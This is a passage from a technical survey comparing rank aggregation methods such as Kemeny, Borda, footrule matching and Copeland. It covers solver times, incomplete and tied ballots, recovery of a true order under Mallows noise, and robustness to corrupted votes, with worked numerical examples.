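Eight Kemeny rankings tie at a cost of 35. They all contain b>e>h in that order, but c can go before, between or after those three items, and a and g can change places. The Borda ranking, c>b>h>e>a>g>d>f, differs from the Kemeny ranking c>b>e>h>a>g>d>f on one pair and from another, b>e>h>c>g>a>d>f, on five. Its cost is 2 higher than that of either one because it puts h above e, although three of the four voters prefer e.

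The profile is small enough to work out all three totals. Fourteen footrule rankings tie, and the Borda ranking is one of them:

| Method | Tied rankings | Kemeny cost | Footrule total | Squared displacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kemeny | 8 | 35 | 56 to 60 | 188 to 220 |
| Borda | 1 | 37 | 54 | 186 |
| Footrule | 14 | 37 to 41 | 54 | 186 to 208 |

Here the Borda ranking has the lowest footrule total and the lowest squared displacement, and its Kemeny score is 5.7% above the minimum. A footrule program might return this ranking or a tied one whose Kemeny score is 17% above the minimum. Squared displacement also varies widely among the tied Kemeny rankings. With so few voters, how a program breaks ties can matter more than which method it uses.

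Four invented ballots cannot show how often this happens in practice, but they do show that a useful comparison on real data would have to report all three totals and the range over tied rankings.

### Running times on current solvers

The running times from 2011 are mainly of historical interest. On a nearly random profile with 50 items and 100 voters, Ali and Meila's integer program took about 20 seconds on an eight-core machine. Across their data, its running time grew roughly as the 1.46th power of the average distance between the Borda ranking and the ballots, so doubling that distance made the program take almost three times as long.

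Exact methods were already practical for smaller problems. Lv (2014), in *An Analysis of Rank Aggregation Algorithms*, used dynamic programming to combine five rankings of the same 40 universities, and compared it with the Borda count and a heuristic. The rankings came from one publisher in successive years, came from different publishers in the same year, or were randomly generated. The exact method performed comparably to the other two when the rankings were not too far apart.

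Phung and Hamel's tests on PrefLib data show how far the limits have moved. Besides their own method, which settles most pairs before calling a solver, they ran a commercial solver with its usual settings after splitting the items by the extended Condorcet criterion. The table gives average total times for profiles with an estimated Mallows φ between 0.8 and 0.9, the most common range in their data:

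| Items | Profiles | Pairs settled first (seconds) | Usual settings (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20–80 | 59 | 0.12 | 2.2 |
| 81–120 | 714 | 0.11 | 5.3 |
| 121–160 | 511 | 0.12 | 6.3 |
| 161–700 | 600 | 0.52 | 27 |
| 321–1,080 | 266 | 1.04 | not run |

The last two rows overlap because the final one covers only profiles whose largest group, after splitting, had more than 200 items. Phung and Hamel did not use their usual settings on those profiles because runs with those settings often exceeded the five-minute limit.

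Settling pairs first does not always save time. For profiles of 20 to 80 items with φ between 0.6 and 0.7, it took about 0.016 seconds in total, twice as long as the usual settings, though the difference is too small to notice.

The amount of noise that a given φ implies depends on the number of items. At φ = 0.9, a Mallows vote on 10 items disagrees with the central ranking on about 43% of the pairs, which is close to chance. With 300 items, it disagrees on only about 6%, because φ mostly affects items that are close together in the central ranking. The large PrefLib profiles therefore contain a good deal of agreement. Ali and Meila's 2011 simulations used φ values of about 0.905, 0.990 and 0.999. Only the first lies in the range of 0.8 to 0.95 where Phung and Hamel place most real profiles with more than 80 items, so most of the simulations were noisier than typical real data of that size.

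The hardest cases have noisy rankings and few voters. Phung and Hamel also simulated 2,400 profiles of 100 items, with 5 to 20 voters and φ from 0.75 to 0.98. Only four remained unsolved after five minutes, all with five voters and φ = 0.98.

The make-up of the data also helps to explain the short times, because many large real profiles consist of rankings made close together in time. In Boehmer and Schaar's collection, for example, 2,422 of the complete profiles each combine one media outlet's rankings of American football teams over a season. An outlet rarely changes its whole ranking from one week to the next, so these profiles should be easier to solve than a set of independent opinions about the same teams.

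For complete rankings of a few hundred items, computing time is now rarely a reason to settle for the Borda count, and it does not prevent anyone from making the missing comparison.

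## Lists that leave items out or contain ties

Search engines return only their first few hundred pages, film fans rate only what they have watched, and jurors may find two entries equally good. The Kemeny rule adapts to such lists fairly easily because it compares items in pairs and can skip any pair missing from a list. The Borda count and footrule matching need a position for every item in every list, so whoever combines the lists has to decide where to place the missing items.

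Much depends on that decision if, among the eleven voters, the six who rank a first list nothing else and the other five still vote b>c>a.

### What an omission means

Romano, Coraggio and colleagues (2026), in *Kemeny median rankings with ties under constraints on the buckets*, distinguish three ways to interpret an omitted item. The voter may never have considered it, so only pairs with both items on the list count. The voter may have rejected it, so all omitted items tie for last place. Or the list may show only that its items rank above the omitted ones, not how the omitted ones compare with each other.

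| Reading | a against b | a against c | b against c | Kemeny ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Omitted items not considered | 0–5 | 0–5 | 5–0 | b>c>a |
| Omitted items tied for last | 6–5 | 6–5 | 5–0, 6 ties | a>b>c |
| Omitted items below the listed ones, not compared with each other | 6–5 | 6–5 | 5–0 | a>b>c |

If the six voters never considered b and c, their lists contain no pairs and have no effect. Under either of the other readings, these six voters are a majority, and a comes first.

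The bottom two rows give the same ranking because a voter who ties b and c adds the same distance whichever of them the consensus puts higher. The rows can differ if the consensus may contain ties. Under Kemeny's distance, a tie in only one of two rankings counts half as much as opposite orders. Putting b above c adds 6 × ½ = 3 to the total distance, while tying them adds 5 × ½ = 2.5. The tied-last reading therefore ties b and c behind a, although all five voters who compared them preferred b.

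A survey that asked 12,765 Europeans which three of seven sources they would trust most to explain a disaster shows the same effect. Romano and colleagues looked for a consensus ranking with three tied groups. When they treated two sources that a respondent hadn't named as tied, the four least-named sources shared the bottom group. When they treated those two sources as not compared, only companies were in the bottom group.

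The choice matters even more when the data are sparse. In the MovieLens data, 6,040 users rated 3,706 films, but only 4.5% of the possible ratings exist. Treating unrated films as unseen gives a top ten that starts with *The Godfather*, *The Shawshank Redemption* and *Schindler's List*. Placing them last mostly ranks films by how many people had seen them, and its top ten is exactly the ten films with the most ratings, headed by *American Beauty*. The two lists share four films.

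A weakness of counting only the pairs on each list is that the Kemeny cost doesn't determine how to interleave two lists with no items in common. Every ranking that keeps each list in order has a cost of zero.

### Borda points for absent items

*An Evaluation of Borda Count Variations Using Ranked Choice Voting Data* (2025) compares three ways to score ballots that omit items. On a complete ballot of n items, the top item gets n points and the bottom item gets 1. The untreated count gives listed items these points and omitted items none. The modified count gives the top item on a list of k items k points, the next k − 1, and so on. The averaged count, which the philosopher Michael Dummett proposed, gives listed items the same points as on a complete ballot and divides the remaining points equally among the omitted items.

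| Convention | Points from a list naming only a | Total for a | Total for b | Total for c | Borda ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untreated | 3, 0, 0 | 23 | 15 | 10 | a>b>c |
| Modified | 1, 0, 0 | 11 | 15 | 10 | b>a>c |
| Averaged | 3, 1.5, 1.5 | 23 | 24 | 19 | b>a>c |

The averaged count gives b the same one-point lead as the original complete ballots because the six voters had split evenly over the order of b and c. If all six had preferred c to b, the averages would have been wrong.

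When lists leave items out, the choice between 3, 2, 1 and 2, 1, 0 points can change the ranking. On complete ballots the two scales always give the same ranking, because the first simply adds one point to every item. On short lists with no points for omitted items, only the listed items get the extra point. If four voters instead of six named only a, a would beat b by 17 to 15 on the 3, 2, 1 scale but lose by 8 to 10 on the 2, 1, 0 scale. *Candidate Moderation under Instant Runoff and Condorcet Voting* (2026) uses the lower scale, so a ballot naming one of four candidates gives that candidate three points and the others none.

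That treatment is called the pessimistic model. The optimistic model gives every omitted candidate the points for the highest place still open. In a 2022 election for school director in Oakland, California, three candidates formed a majority cycle. *Ranked Choice Bedlam in a 2022 Oakland School Director Election* (2023) reports that, without write-in candidates, Hutchinson wins the Borda count under the optimistic model and Resnick wins under the pessimistic one. With write-ins included, Hutchinson wins under both.

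The modified count encourages voters to complete their ballots but gives less influence to those who don't. *An Evaluation of Borda Count Variations* considers this undemocratic and prefers the averaged count. Dwork and colleagues are less confident in averaging and note that any way of assigning scores to unranked items produces undesirable results on some profiles. Their own search-engine experiment probably contains many such cases.

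### Induced and scaled distances

To compare a full ranking with a partial list, Dwork and colleagues delete from the ranking every item that the list lacks. The induced distance is the Kendall tau or footrule distance between what remains and the list. For example, deleting all but b and d from a>b>c>d>e leaves b>d. The induced distance from the list d>b is then 1 for Kendall tau and 2 for footrule.

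Minimising the total induced footrule distance is NP-hard, even when every list has only two items. A list x>y adds 0 to the total if the consensus agrees with it and 2 if it does not. If each list is treated as an arc from x to y, the best consensus contradicts as few arcs as possible, which is the feedback arc set problem again. The matching method fails because it needs a fixed distance for each item in each position, but an item's induced position depends on which other items from the same list are above it in the consensus.

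Dwork and colleagues restore the table by dividing each position by the length of its list. The scaled footrule distance between a full ranking σ of n items and a partial list τ is

the sum, over the items i in τ, of |σ(i)/n − τ(i)/|τ||,

where |τ| is the number of items in the list. The cost of putting item i in position p is then the sum of |τ(i)/|τ| − p/n| over the lists that contain i. These costs do not depend on the other items, so the usual matching algorithm finds the minimum.

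The result is a heuristic for the induced problem. In the same five-item example, d and b have scaled positions 1/2 and 1 in the list d>b, and 4/5 and 2/5 in the full ranking, so the scaled distance is 0.3 + 0.6 = 0.9. Swapping b and d in the full ranking makes it agree with the list, but the scaled distance is then 0.1 + 0.2 = 0.3 rather than 0. The proof that footrule matching has an approximation factor of 2 does not apply here, because it requires a ranking with the lowest footrule distance.

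Scaling also treats a list's items as if they were spread evenly over the whole ranking, which works badly for very short lists. If a list names only a, then a gets the scaled position 1/1 = 1, the same as last place. In the eleven-voter example, the six votes for a therefore count as placing it last, and the scaled footrule returns b>c>a. In a search engine's list of a hundred pages, the top page has a scaled position of 0.01, so this problem almost disappears. But the hundredth page still has a scaled position of 1, even though the search engine presumably ranks it above every page it left out.

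### Merging seven search engines

In 2001 Dwork and colleagues tested these methods on the top 100 results from AltaVista, AllTheWeb, Excite, Google, HotBot, Lycos and Northern Light. The paper reports 38 queries but lists only 37, including "cheese", "volcano" and "parallel architecture".

The engines returned few of the same pages. Averages per query were:

| Engines returning the page | Pages | Share of all pages |
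|---|---|---|
| One only | 284.5 | 67% |
| Two | 84.0 | 20% |
| Three | 27.2 | 6% |
| Four | 12.9 | 3% |
| Five | 8.1 | 2% |
| Six | 4.7 | 1% |
| All seven | 1.8 | 0.4% |

These add up to about 423 pages, which form about 89,000 pairs. Seven lists of 100 can include at most 34,650 of those pairs, so the lists give no direct evidence about the order of more than 60% of all the pairs.

Besides the Borda count and scaled footrule matching, Dwork and colleagues tried four methods based on Markov chains, or random walks from page to page. In the most successful, MC4, each step picks a page at random from all the pages on the lists. The walk moves to that page if most of the lists that contain both it and the current page rank it higher, and otherwise stays where it is. MC4 ranks pages by the share of time the walk spends on each in the long run.

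For the original eleven complete ballots, the walk eventually reaches a and never leaves, because a beats both other items. Removing a and repeating the walk puts b next, which gives a>b>c. In the earlier four-item example with overlapping cycles, the walk spends 40% of its time on b and 20% on each of the others. MC4 therefore places b first, as the Kemeny rankings do, but leaves the other three tied. Like Copeland's method, which it generalises, MC4 does not use the size of each majority.

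The table gives average distances from the engines' lists, scaled by the largest possible value, before and after local Kemenization, the procedure that moves items up past neighbours they beat:

| Method | Kendall, before | Kendall, after | Induced footrule, before | Induced footrule, after | Scaled footrule, before | Scaled footrule, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Borda | 0.221 | 0.214 | 0.353 | 0.345 | 0.440 | 0.438 |
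| Scaled footrule | 0.112 | 0.111 | 0.168 | 0.167 | 0.137 | 0.137 |
| MC4 | 0.105 | 0.104 | 0.151 | 0.149 | 0.181 | 0.181 |

The Borda ranking contradicted about 22% of the pairs on the engines' lists, compared with about 11% for the other two methods. MC4's average Kendall distance was 0.104, and the minimum can't be higher than that, so Borda's average was at least 2.1 times the minimum. Local Kemenization barely narrowed the gap. On complete rankings, Ali and Meila found that Borda exceeded the minimum by at most 2.5%.

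Scaled footrule matching gave the lowest scaled footrule distance, but MC4 gave a lower induced footrule distance. This confirms that minimising the scaled distance only approximates minimising the induced one.

These numbers measure agreement with the search engines rather than how useful the merged results were. Dwork and colleagues looked at spam separately, using nine hand-picked pages that they thought at least two engines had ranked too highly. The results for these examples are encouraging. One page about organic vegetables, which an engine had ranked first, fell to 77th under scaled footrule matching and 93rd under MC4, both after local Kemenization.

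### Why the Borda count did so badly

The paper's account of the experiment does not state how many points absent pages received. Suppose each absent page received the average of the positions left over. With 423 pages and lists of 100, that is the average of positions 101 to 423, which is 262. Suppose also that one engine ranks page x first and the other six omit it, while two engines rank page y 99th and the other five omit it. The positions total 1 + 6 × 262 = 1,573 for x and 2 × 99 + 5 × 262 = 1,508 for y. Borda therefore ranks y above x, even if the only engine that returned both pages ranked x first and y 99th.

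Under this convention, any page returned by two engines finishes above every page returned by just one, because a second appearance gains at least 162 places and positions within a list differ by at most 99. About 43% of the pages on an average list appeared on no other list. If those pages were spread randomly through the list, moving them all below the others would reverse about 24% of its pairs, close to the 22% that Dwork and colleagues measured. Shared pages probably tended to rank higher, which would reduce the effect, but on this estimate absent pages could explain most of Borda's poor result.

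Another of the Markov chains, MC3, supports this explanation. From a page, MC3 picks a random list that contains it, then a random page from that list, and moves if the new page ranks higher. On complete lists, one step from a random starting page gives the Borda ranking. On the search results, MC3 had a Kendall distance of 0.116, almost half of Borda's. The test is imperfect because MC3 takes many steps instead of one. But MC3 uses only comparisons that the lists contain, which seems to matter much more than the difference between Borda's scoring and majority voting.

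Ali and Meila's experiments hid this problem because they filled in the missing positions in the web rankings and used them in both the Borda count and the Kemeny cost. Dwork and colleagues' scoring did not reward a consensus ranking for matching guessed positions. The two experiments also used different numbers of engines, so the difference between 2.5% and more than 100% cannot be attributed to missing pages alone.

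Later work on machine learning also suggests that the treatment of missing data matters more than Borda's formula. Wang, Alfaro and Bengs (2025), in *A comparative analysis of rank aggregation methods for the partial label ranking*, train a model to predict how a person would order a set of labels, with ties allowed. The model estimates the probability that each label ranks above each other label. A label's Borda score is the average of its probabilities, so labels missing from a ranking don't have to be assigned a position. With incomplete training data, versions of Borda and Copeland that tie labels with close scores consistently beat the leading specialised method. The Markov-chain methods were not competitive.

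### What a tie should cost

Ties in the input are easier to handle than omissions. For the Borda count and footrule matching, tied items can each take the average of the places they share. For example, two items tied for second and third both get 2.5. Every item still has one position on every ballot, so sorting and matching work as before.

*Comparing and aggregating rankings with ties* (2004), by Ronald Fagin and colleagues, introduced a penalty p for distances based on pairs. Each pair that is tied in one ranking and ordered in the other adds p to the distance, and each pair that the two rankings put in opposite orders adds 1. According to *A Post-Processing Approach to Fairness in Tie-Aware Rankings* (2026), Fagin and colleagues generalised both the Kendall tau and footrule distances to get four measures, and proved that the four differ from one another by at most constant factors.

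*Designing Rules to Pick a Rule* (2025) notes that the penalty p can't be zero, because a method could then avoid all disagreement by tying everything. It sets p at ½. The triangle inequality requires p ≥ ½, because the distance from a>b to b>a is 2p by way of a tie and 1 directly. With p = ½, the distance is half of Kemeny and Snell's original one.

In 2015 Brancotte, Yang and colleagues, in *Rank aggregation with ties*, set p at 1, so that a tie in only one ranking costs as much as opposite orders. Romano and colleagues point out that this is a different objective from Kemeny's. Suppose four voters prefer a to b, three prefer b to a and three tie them:

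| Consensus | Cost with p = ½ | Cost with p = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| a above b | 3 + 1.5 = 4.5 | 3 + 3 = 6 |
| a and b tied | 3.5 | 7 |

With p = ½, tying a pair is best when the number of voters who tie the two items exceeds the majority's margin. With p = 1, it is best only when that number exceeds the majority itself. If no voter submits a tie and p = ½, a consensus with ties can never beat the best one without them.

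Brancotte and colleagues wrote an integer program for the exact problem and adapted KwikSort so that items can tie with the pivot. Romano and colleagues tested the adapted KwikSort under Kemeny's distance on 83 problems for which they knew the minimum. These were 19 real data sets, including rankings of universities and cities, and 64 simulated ones. The table gives the extra disagreement as a share of all the voters' pairwise comparisons, with p = ½. The KwikSort results are the best of 100 runs.

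| Method | Problems solved optimally | Average excess | Largest excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| BOLT | 72 | 0.0004% | 0.004% |
| BioConsert | 66 | 0.001% | 0.01% |
| KwikSort with ties | 17 | 0.13% | 0.41% |
| Median positions, then grouping | 7 | 1.8% | 8.5% |
| KwikSort without ties | 4 | 3.2% | 45% |

BioConsert is a local search that moves one item at a time, either to a place of its own or into a tie. BOLT, by Romano and colleagues, adds a step that finds the best way to cut a fixed order into tied groups. The median method, by Fagin and colleagues, is the closest to a footrule ranking. It sorts items by median position and groups them to minimise the footrule distance, so it unsurprisingly does worse than methods that minimise Kemeny's distance directly.

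The 45% for KwikSort without ties probably comes from data in which most voters tie most items. In an extreme case, a reviewing exercise for a computer science conference, 201 reviewers sorted 613 papers into four categories, and each put most papers in the same one. When ties are allowed, the only Kemeny ranking ties all 613 papers, so it doesn't help anyone choose which papers to assign.

### Asking for only the top places

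One remedy is to require a top-k list, with k items in order and all the others tied below them. Romano and colleagues prove that, if the voters' rankings contain no ties, the objective value of such a list splits into a Borda-type score for each chosen item and a Kemeny score for the order among them. When k is small and there are many items, the Borda scores largely determine which items make the list.

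For the original eleven complete ballots, the best top-1 list has b on top, although the Kemeny ranking starts with a. With b on top and the others tied, the total penalty is 6 + 3 + 5.5 = 14.5. With a on top, it is 5 + 5 + 5.5 = 15.5. Voters' comparisons between the tied items add 5.5 either way, so the winner is the item that loses the fewest comparisons, which is the Borda winner. Someone who wants the first item of a Kemeny ranking should therefore compute the whole ranking instead of the best top-1 list.

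Each Eurovision juror ranks every song except the one from their own country, which Romano and colleagues treat as not considered. The contest combines the rankings within each country and then adds up points for the top ten, a two-stage method similar to Borda's. Across 18 shows from 2016 to 2022, the best top-ten list under Kemeny's distance shared eight to ten songs with the list based on jury points, and the two lists had the same winner in 16 shows. The Kemeny list agreed more closely with the jurors, but only by 0.0006 to 0.018 on a scale from −1 to 1.

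Fairness requirements can also be easier to handle when the list is short. *Fairness in Aggregation* gives a polynomial-time method for finding the best top-k list that meets them, then extends that list to a full ranking in about n²N + n³ steps. The full ranking is only approximately optimal because finding the best one is NP-hard.

### Large data sets

Biologists often have to combine lists that both omit items and contain ties. A researcher looking for genes linked to a disease may search a database several times with different synonyms, and *Reliability-Aware and Graph-Based Approach for Rank Aggregation of Biological Data* describes users combining lists of hundreds of answers by hand. *Efficient, robust and effective rank aggregation for massive biological datasets* splits such problems into smaller parts, many of which an exact algorithm can solve. It also identifies groups of items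 whose relative order is the same in every optimal consensus. This helps a biologist decide which genes to study first, because it separates an order that the data support from one that depends on how the program broke ties.

Romano and colleagues tested BOLT on 85 PrefLib profiles with ties and between 100 and about 2,800 items. Its median gap from a lower bound was 0.68%, compared with 0.96% for an earlier method that splits the items into groups, and no profile took longer than 142 seconds. On 733 smaller simulated problems with known minimums, BOLT found the minimum 153 times when started from a Borda-type ranking alone, 199 times from Copeland's ranking, and 405 times from the best of the voters' own rankings.

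## Recovering a known order and resisting outlying votes

A low Kemeny cost means that a ranking agrees with the votes. When the votes are imperfect reports of a true order, the user may care more about how close the ranking comes to that order. Agreement with the votes and closeness to the true order usually favour the same ranking when there are many votes, but they can conflict when there are few, because the ranking that best fits the votes also fits some of their mistakes.

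For the eleven voters, for example, the Kemeny ranking a>b>c is the most likely true order under the Mallows model with φ = 0.8, as before, but it gets 1.10 pairs wrong on average, against 1.08 for the Borda ranking b>a>c. Each order that puts b above a is less likely than a>b>c, but together these orders have a probability of 51%.

### Why all three methods find the order in the end

Under the Mallows model, a ranking is less likely the farther it is from the true order in Kendall tau distance. If a is above b in the true order, swapping them in any ranking that places a above b increases this distance, making the ranking less likely. The swap pairs every ranking that has b above a with a more likely one that has a above b, so voters put a above b more often than not. As the number of votes grows, the majority preference on every pair comes to match the true order, and the Kemeny rule returns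 that order.

The same pairing shows that a is in the top k places more often than b, for every k from 1 to n − 1. An item's Borda score is the number of ballots that rank it first, plus the number that rank it in the top 2, and so on up to the top n − 1, so a has the higher expected score. With three items and φ = 0.5, noise moves the expected positions from 1, 2 and 3 to 1.57, 2 and 2.43, which are closer together but still in the right order.

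Footrule matching depends on these counts too. Suppose a ranking has b in position p and a in a lower position q. Swapping them reduces the total footrule distance by twice the sum of a's leads over b in top-k appearances, for k from p to q − 1. Once all the leads are positive, only the true order is optimal.

In *When Do Noisy Votes Reveal the Truth?*, Caragiannis, Procaccia and Shah (2015) proved such results for two families of rules, one based on majorities and the other on top-k counts. Both families also recover the true order under any noise that makes rankings less likely the further they are from the truth, whether distance is measured by Kendall tau, the footrule or the largest movement of any one item.

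Sorting items by median position, the shortcut for footrule matching, does not always recover the known order. With three items, the best one comes first on a fraction 1/(1 + φ + φ²) of the ballots, which is less than half when φ is above about 0.62. All three items then have a median position of 2, however many people vote.

### How many votes each method needs

Under the Mallows model, a voter orders two neighbouring items of the true ranking correctly with probability 1/(1 + φ), and does at least as well on every other pair. A version of the argument by Caragiannis and colleagues shows that all the majorities are correct with probability at least 1 − ε once

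N ≥ 2 × ((1 + φ)/(1 − φ))² × ln(n²/2ε).

With φ = 0.5 and a 5% risk of error, about 125 votes are enough for 10 items and about 290 for 1,000. The number of votes grows only with the logarithm of the number of items. Caragiannis and colleagues proved that no method can improve on this rate, and that the Kemeny rule, with ties broken at random, needs no more votes than any other method.

Ranking items by how often they come first does far worse, because the weakest items almost never come first. With 30 items and φ = 0.5, this method needs more than 33 million votes for a 75% chance of finding the true order.

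Caragiannis and colleagues proved only that on the order of n² ln(n/ε) votes are enough for the Borda count. Their proof allows an item's position to vary over the whole ranking. Sima, Rana and Milenkovic (2024), in *Federated Aggregation of Mallows Rankings*, showed that an item lands d places from its true position with probability at most φ^d in either direction, so large errors are rare however long the ranking is. This reduces the number of votes required to order log(n/ε) for any fixed φ, the same rate as the Kemeny rule.

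The constants in this bound are too large for planning a survey. For 10 items, φ = 0.5 and a 5% risk, the formula of Sima and colleagues gives a requirement of nearly eight million votes, although simulations with 100 votes come close to the true order. No comparable vote count seems to exist for footrule matching.

Incomplete ballots raise the number of votes needed to recover the true order. Fotakis, Kalavasis and Stavropoulos (2020), in *Aggregating Incomplete and Noisy Rankings*, let each voter rank only some of the items and obtained matching upper and lower bounds on this number, provided that every pair appears together often enough. When voters list only their top k items, the Borda count needs more votes to order items further down the true ranking. *Concentric mixtures of Mallows models for top-k rankings* (2020) gives a bound on the votes needed that grows as a power of the item's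 true position.

### When Copeland's rule beats the Kemeny rule

In simulations with six items, de Weerdt, Gerding and Stein (2016), in *Minimising the Rank Aggregation Error*, found that the most likely ranking can be a poor choice when votes are few and incomplete. They simulated 5 to 50 voters, who judged each pair correctly with probability 2/3 (equivalent to φ = 0.5). Each item was missing from a ballot with probability 0.7.

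The study compared the Kemeny rule with Copeland's rule, the scaled footrule and several versions of the Borda count. The benchmark was an optimal rule that picks the ranking with the lowest expected Kendall tau distance from the true ranking. On average, the Kemeny ranking had about 0.5 more wrong pairs than the optimal ranking, out of 15 pairs. Copeland's rule, which sorts items by their number of majority wins, did significantly better than the Kemeny rule and sometimes matched the optimum.

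These ballots list only 1.8 items on average, and a given pair appears together on only 9% of them, so even 50 voters compare each pair only four or five times. Many pairs end in a tie or have no comparisons, which leaves many Kemeny rankings tied.

In an example by de Weerdt and colleagues, there are three items and the only vote is a>b. The rankings a>b>c, a>c>b and c>a>b all have a Kemeny cost of zero, and if voters make no mistakes, each is equally likely to be the true order. Choosing a>c>b gives an expected error of 2/3 of a pair, compared with one pair for either of the others. Copeland's rule also puts c in the middle if a tied comparison counts as half a win. Its advantage in the experiment may therefore come largely from placing items with little voting data near the middle, whereas a program that returns an arbitrary Kemeny ranking may place them elsewhere.

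The results were similar on real data from an experiment in which people ordered pictures by number of dots. These profiles had four items and 10 to 50 voters, and de Weerdt and colleagues again removed items with probability 0.7. The agreement is useful because the dot rankings did not come from a Mallows model.

Local Kemenization significantly improved most of the methods in both experiments. De Weerdt and colleagues state a theorem that swapping two neighbours to match the majority always lowers the expected error under the Mallows model. The eleven voters are a counterexample. A majority prefers a to b, but when φ is above about 0.72, moving from b>a>c to a>b>c raises the expected error. The votes about c also carry information about a and b, which the theorem does not account for. The measured improvements still stand, but similar ones are not guaranteed for every profile.

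The optimal rule is also not a practical replacement for larger problems, because computing the expected error of even one ranking is as hard as counting all the complete rankings that fit a partial order. No fast exact algorithm is known for that counting problem.

### Using the Kemeny ranking as the truth

Boehmer and colleagues also looked for a method that detects the "true" ranking. They concluded that the most suitable one is to choose a winner, give it the next place, remove it from the ballots and repeat. But their main test measured distance from the Kemeny ranking, not from the central ranking that generated the votes.

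The approach helped greatly when the winner at each step was the item with the most first places. The result stayed very close to the Kemeny ranking up to a noise level of 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, at which the two rankings differed on an average of 0.4% of pairs. The approach brought no such gain with Borda scores, so the test gives little reason to replace the ordinary Borda count.

The Kemeny ranking is a less reliable proxy for the true order when votes are noisier. With 10 items and 100 voters, as in these simulations, the majority misorders only 1% to 2% of pairs that are adjacent in the true order at a noise level of 0.5, but about a third at 0.9. At the higher level, a method can be close to the Kemeny ranking without being close to the true order, so comparing methods with the Kemeny ranking is informative mainly at low and moderate noise.

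### A ranking shared by more than half the voters

In *Voting Rules As Error-Correcting Codes*, Procaccia, Shah and Zick let an adversary choose the voters' mistakes instead of assuming they are random, and limit only the votes' average distance from the true ranking. If that average is t in Kendall tau distance, a Kemeny ranking is within 2t of the true ranking. A Kemeny ranking minimises the average distance from the votes, so its average is no greater than the true ranking's, which is t. By the triangle inequality, the distance between the two rankings is at most the sum of their average distances from the votes. The same argument works for a footrule ranking if footrule distance replaces Kendall tau.

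The triangle inequality gives a stronger result when more than half the voters submit the same ranking r. Let M be the number who do, and let x be any other ranking. For these M voters, choosing x instead of r adds M × d(x, r) to the total distance. For any other voter with ranking y, it saves at most d(x, r), because d(r, y) ≤ d(r, x) + d(x, y). So

total for x − total for r ≥ M × d(x, r) − (N − M) × d(x, r) = (2M − N) × d(x, r).

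If M of the N voters submit the same ranking r, and M is more than half of N, then r is the only ranking that minimises the total distance to the votes. This holds under any metric, including Kendall tau and the footrule, whatever the other voters submit.

Squared displacement is not a metric, so the proof does not apply to the Borda count. Suppose three voters rank a>b>c and two rank b>c>a. The positions add up to 9 for a, 8 for b and 13 for c, so the Borda ranking is b>a>c, even though three of the five voters submitted a>b>c.

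| Ranking | Kemeny cost | Footrule total | Squared displacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| a>b>c | **4** | **8** | 12 |
| b>a>c | 5 | 10 | **10** |
| b>c>a | 6 | 12 | 18 |

Borda's threshold of (n − 1)/n of the votes also applies to whole rankings, so a group that agrees on a ranking of ten items needs more than 90% of the votes to guarantee that result. This is because a dissenter can take two adjacent items in the group's ranking and put the lower one first and the higher one last, which offsets n − 1 voters who rank them one place apart.

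### Corrupted ballots in simulations

Honest voters rarely submit identical rankings, so the majority proof does not settle how the methods cope in practice. *Decentralized Ranking Aggregation via Gossip* reports a direct comparison on profiles of 100 rankings of eight items. In each profile, 70 rankings came from a Mallows model with φ = 0.5. The other 30 were either completely random or drawn towards the reverse of the true order. The table gives the average number of wrong pairs, out of 28, over 100 trials:

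| Method | 30% random ballots | 30% drawn towards the reverse |
|---|---|---|
| Kemeny | 0.06 | 0.58 |
| Copeland | 0.07 | 0.59 |
| Borda | 0.25 | 0.91 |
| Sorted medians | 1.04 | 1.26 |

The Kemeny rule and Copeland's rule did equally well. The Borda count made more mistakes but averaged less than one wrong pair. Applying local Kemenization to the Borda ranking removed almost all of its excess Kemeny cost.

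The last row shows the paper's footrule method, which uses the sorted-median shortcut instead of exact matching. Ties between medians can explain most of its error. With 30% random ballots and many voters, the eight items have median positions of 2, 3, 3, 4, 5, 6, 6 and 7. Breaking the two ties at random gives an average of one wrong pair, close to the measured 1.04. Exact matching would recover the true order with enough votes, because random ballots add equally to every item's top-k counts. The table is therefore weak evidence against exact footrule matching.

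The paper describes the corrupted ballots in the second column in two ways. In the text they are exact reversals, while the caption mentions a Mallows model centred on the reversal. Honest voters order neighbouring items correctly two thirds of the time. If the other 30% submit the exact reversal, only 70% × 2/3 = 47% of all votes support the true order of two neighbours. Most majorities between neighbours would then be wrong, which is hard to reconcile with an average error of 0.58. If the corrupted voters are instead as noisy as the honest ones, the support is 57%, and chance produces about 0.6 wrong pairs with 100 votes, so the measurements fit the caption's version.

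The Borda count would do better than the Kemeny rule if the outlying votes were exact reversals of the true order. On average, an honest ballot adds 1/3 of a vote to the pairwise margin for the true order of two neighbours, and at least 0.64 places to the Borda gap between them. A reversed ballot subtracts 1 from each. With many voters, the Kemeny rule therefore withstands up to 25% exact reversals and the Borda count about 39%. At 30%, the Kemeny ranking gets four pairs wrong and the Borda ranking none.

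A more targeted attack has the opposite effect. To reverse the top two items, corrupted voters can put the second item first and the best item last. Each such ballot cuts the best item's Borda lead by 7 places but its majority by only one vote. About 8% of the ballots are enough to reverse the two items under the Borda count, while the majority between them holds until 25% of the ballots are corrupted. Which method is more robust therefore depends on how the outlying voters rank the items.

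### How few ballots can change the result

Statisticians measure this kind of robustness with a breakdown function, which gives the smallest share of votes that must change to move the result by a chosen distance. Goibert, Calauzènes and colleagues (2023) adapted it to consensus rankings in *Robust Consensus in Ranking Data Analysis*. They proved a lower bound that applies to any distance and an upper bound for the Kemeny rule.

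In one example with four items, changing less than 5% of the votes reverses the order of more than half of the pairs in the Kemeny ranking. In the same example, none of Kendall tau, squared displacement and the footrule is the most robust choice for every size of change. The Kemeny ranking is hard to change when almost everyone agrees but easy when votes are nearly random. If the votes are concentrated on two rankings that differ by one swap, changing a few votes can reverse that swap, but a larger change to the Kemeny ranking requires changing many more.

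Changing one ballot among the eleven voters can reverse two pairs in the Kemeny ranking. If an a>b>c voter switches to c>b>a, both of a's 6–5 victories become defeats, and the Kemeny ranking changes from a>b>c to b>c>a. The footrule ranking stays b>c>a. The Borda count still puts b first, but a and c now tie.

*Decentralized Ranking Aggregation via Gossip* simulated voters exchanging messages over a network and tested the Borda count and Copeland's rule against ballots corrupted by exact reversal. With 500 voters and 15 items, the order of at least one pair changed when 15.7% of ballots were corrupted under the Borda count and 8.3% under Copeland's rule. With seven items, both figures were 12%. The test stopped after 7,500 exchanges, so these thresholds also reflect incomplete communication. With 100 voters, 1%, the smallest share tested, was enough under both methods.

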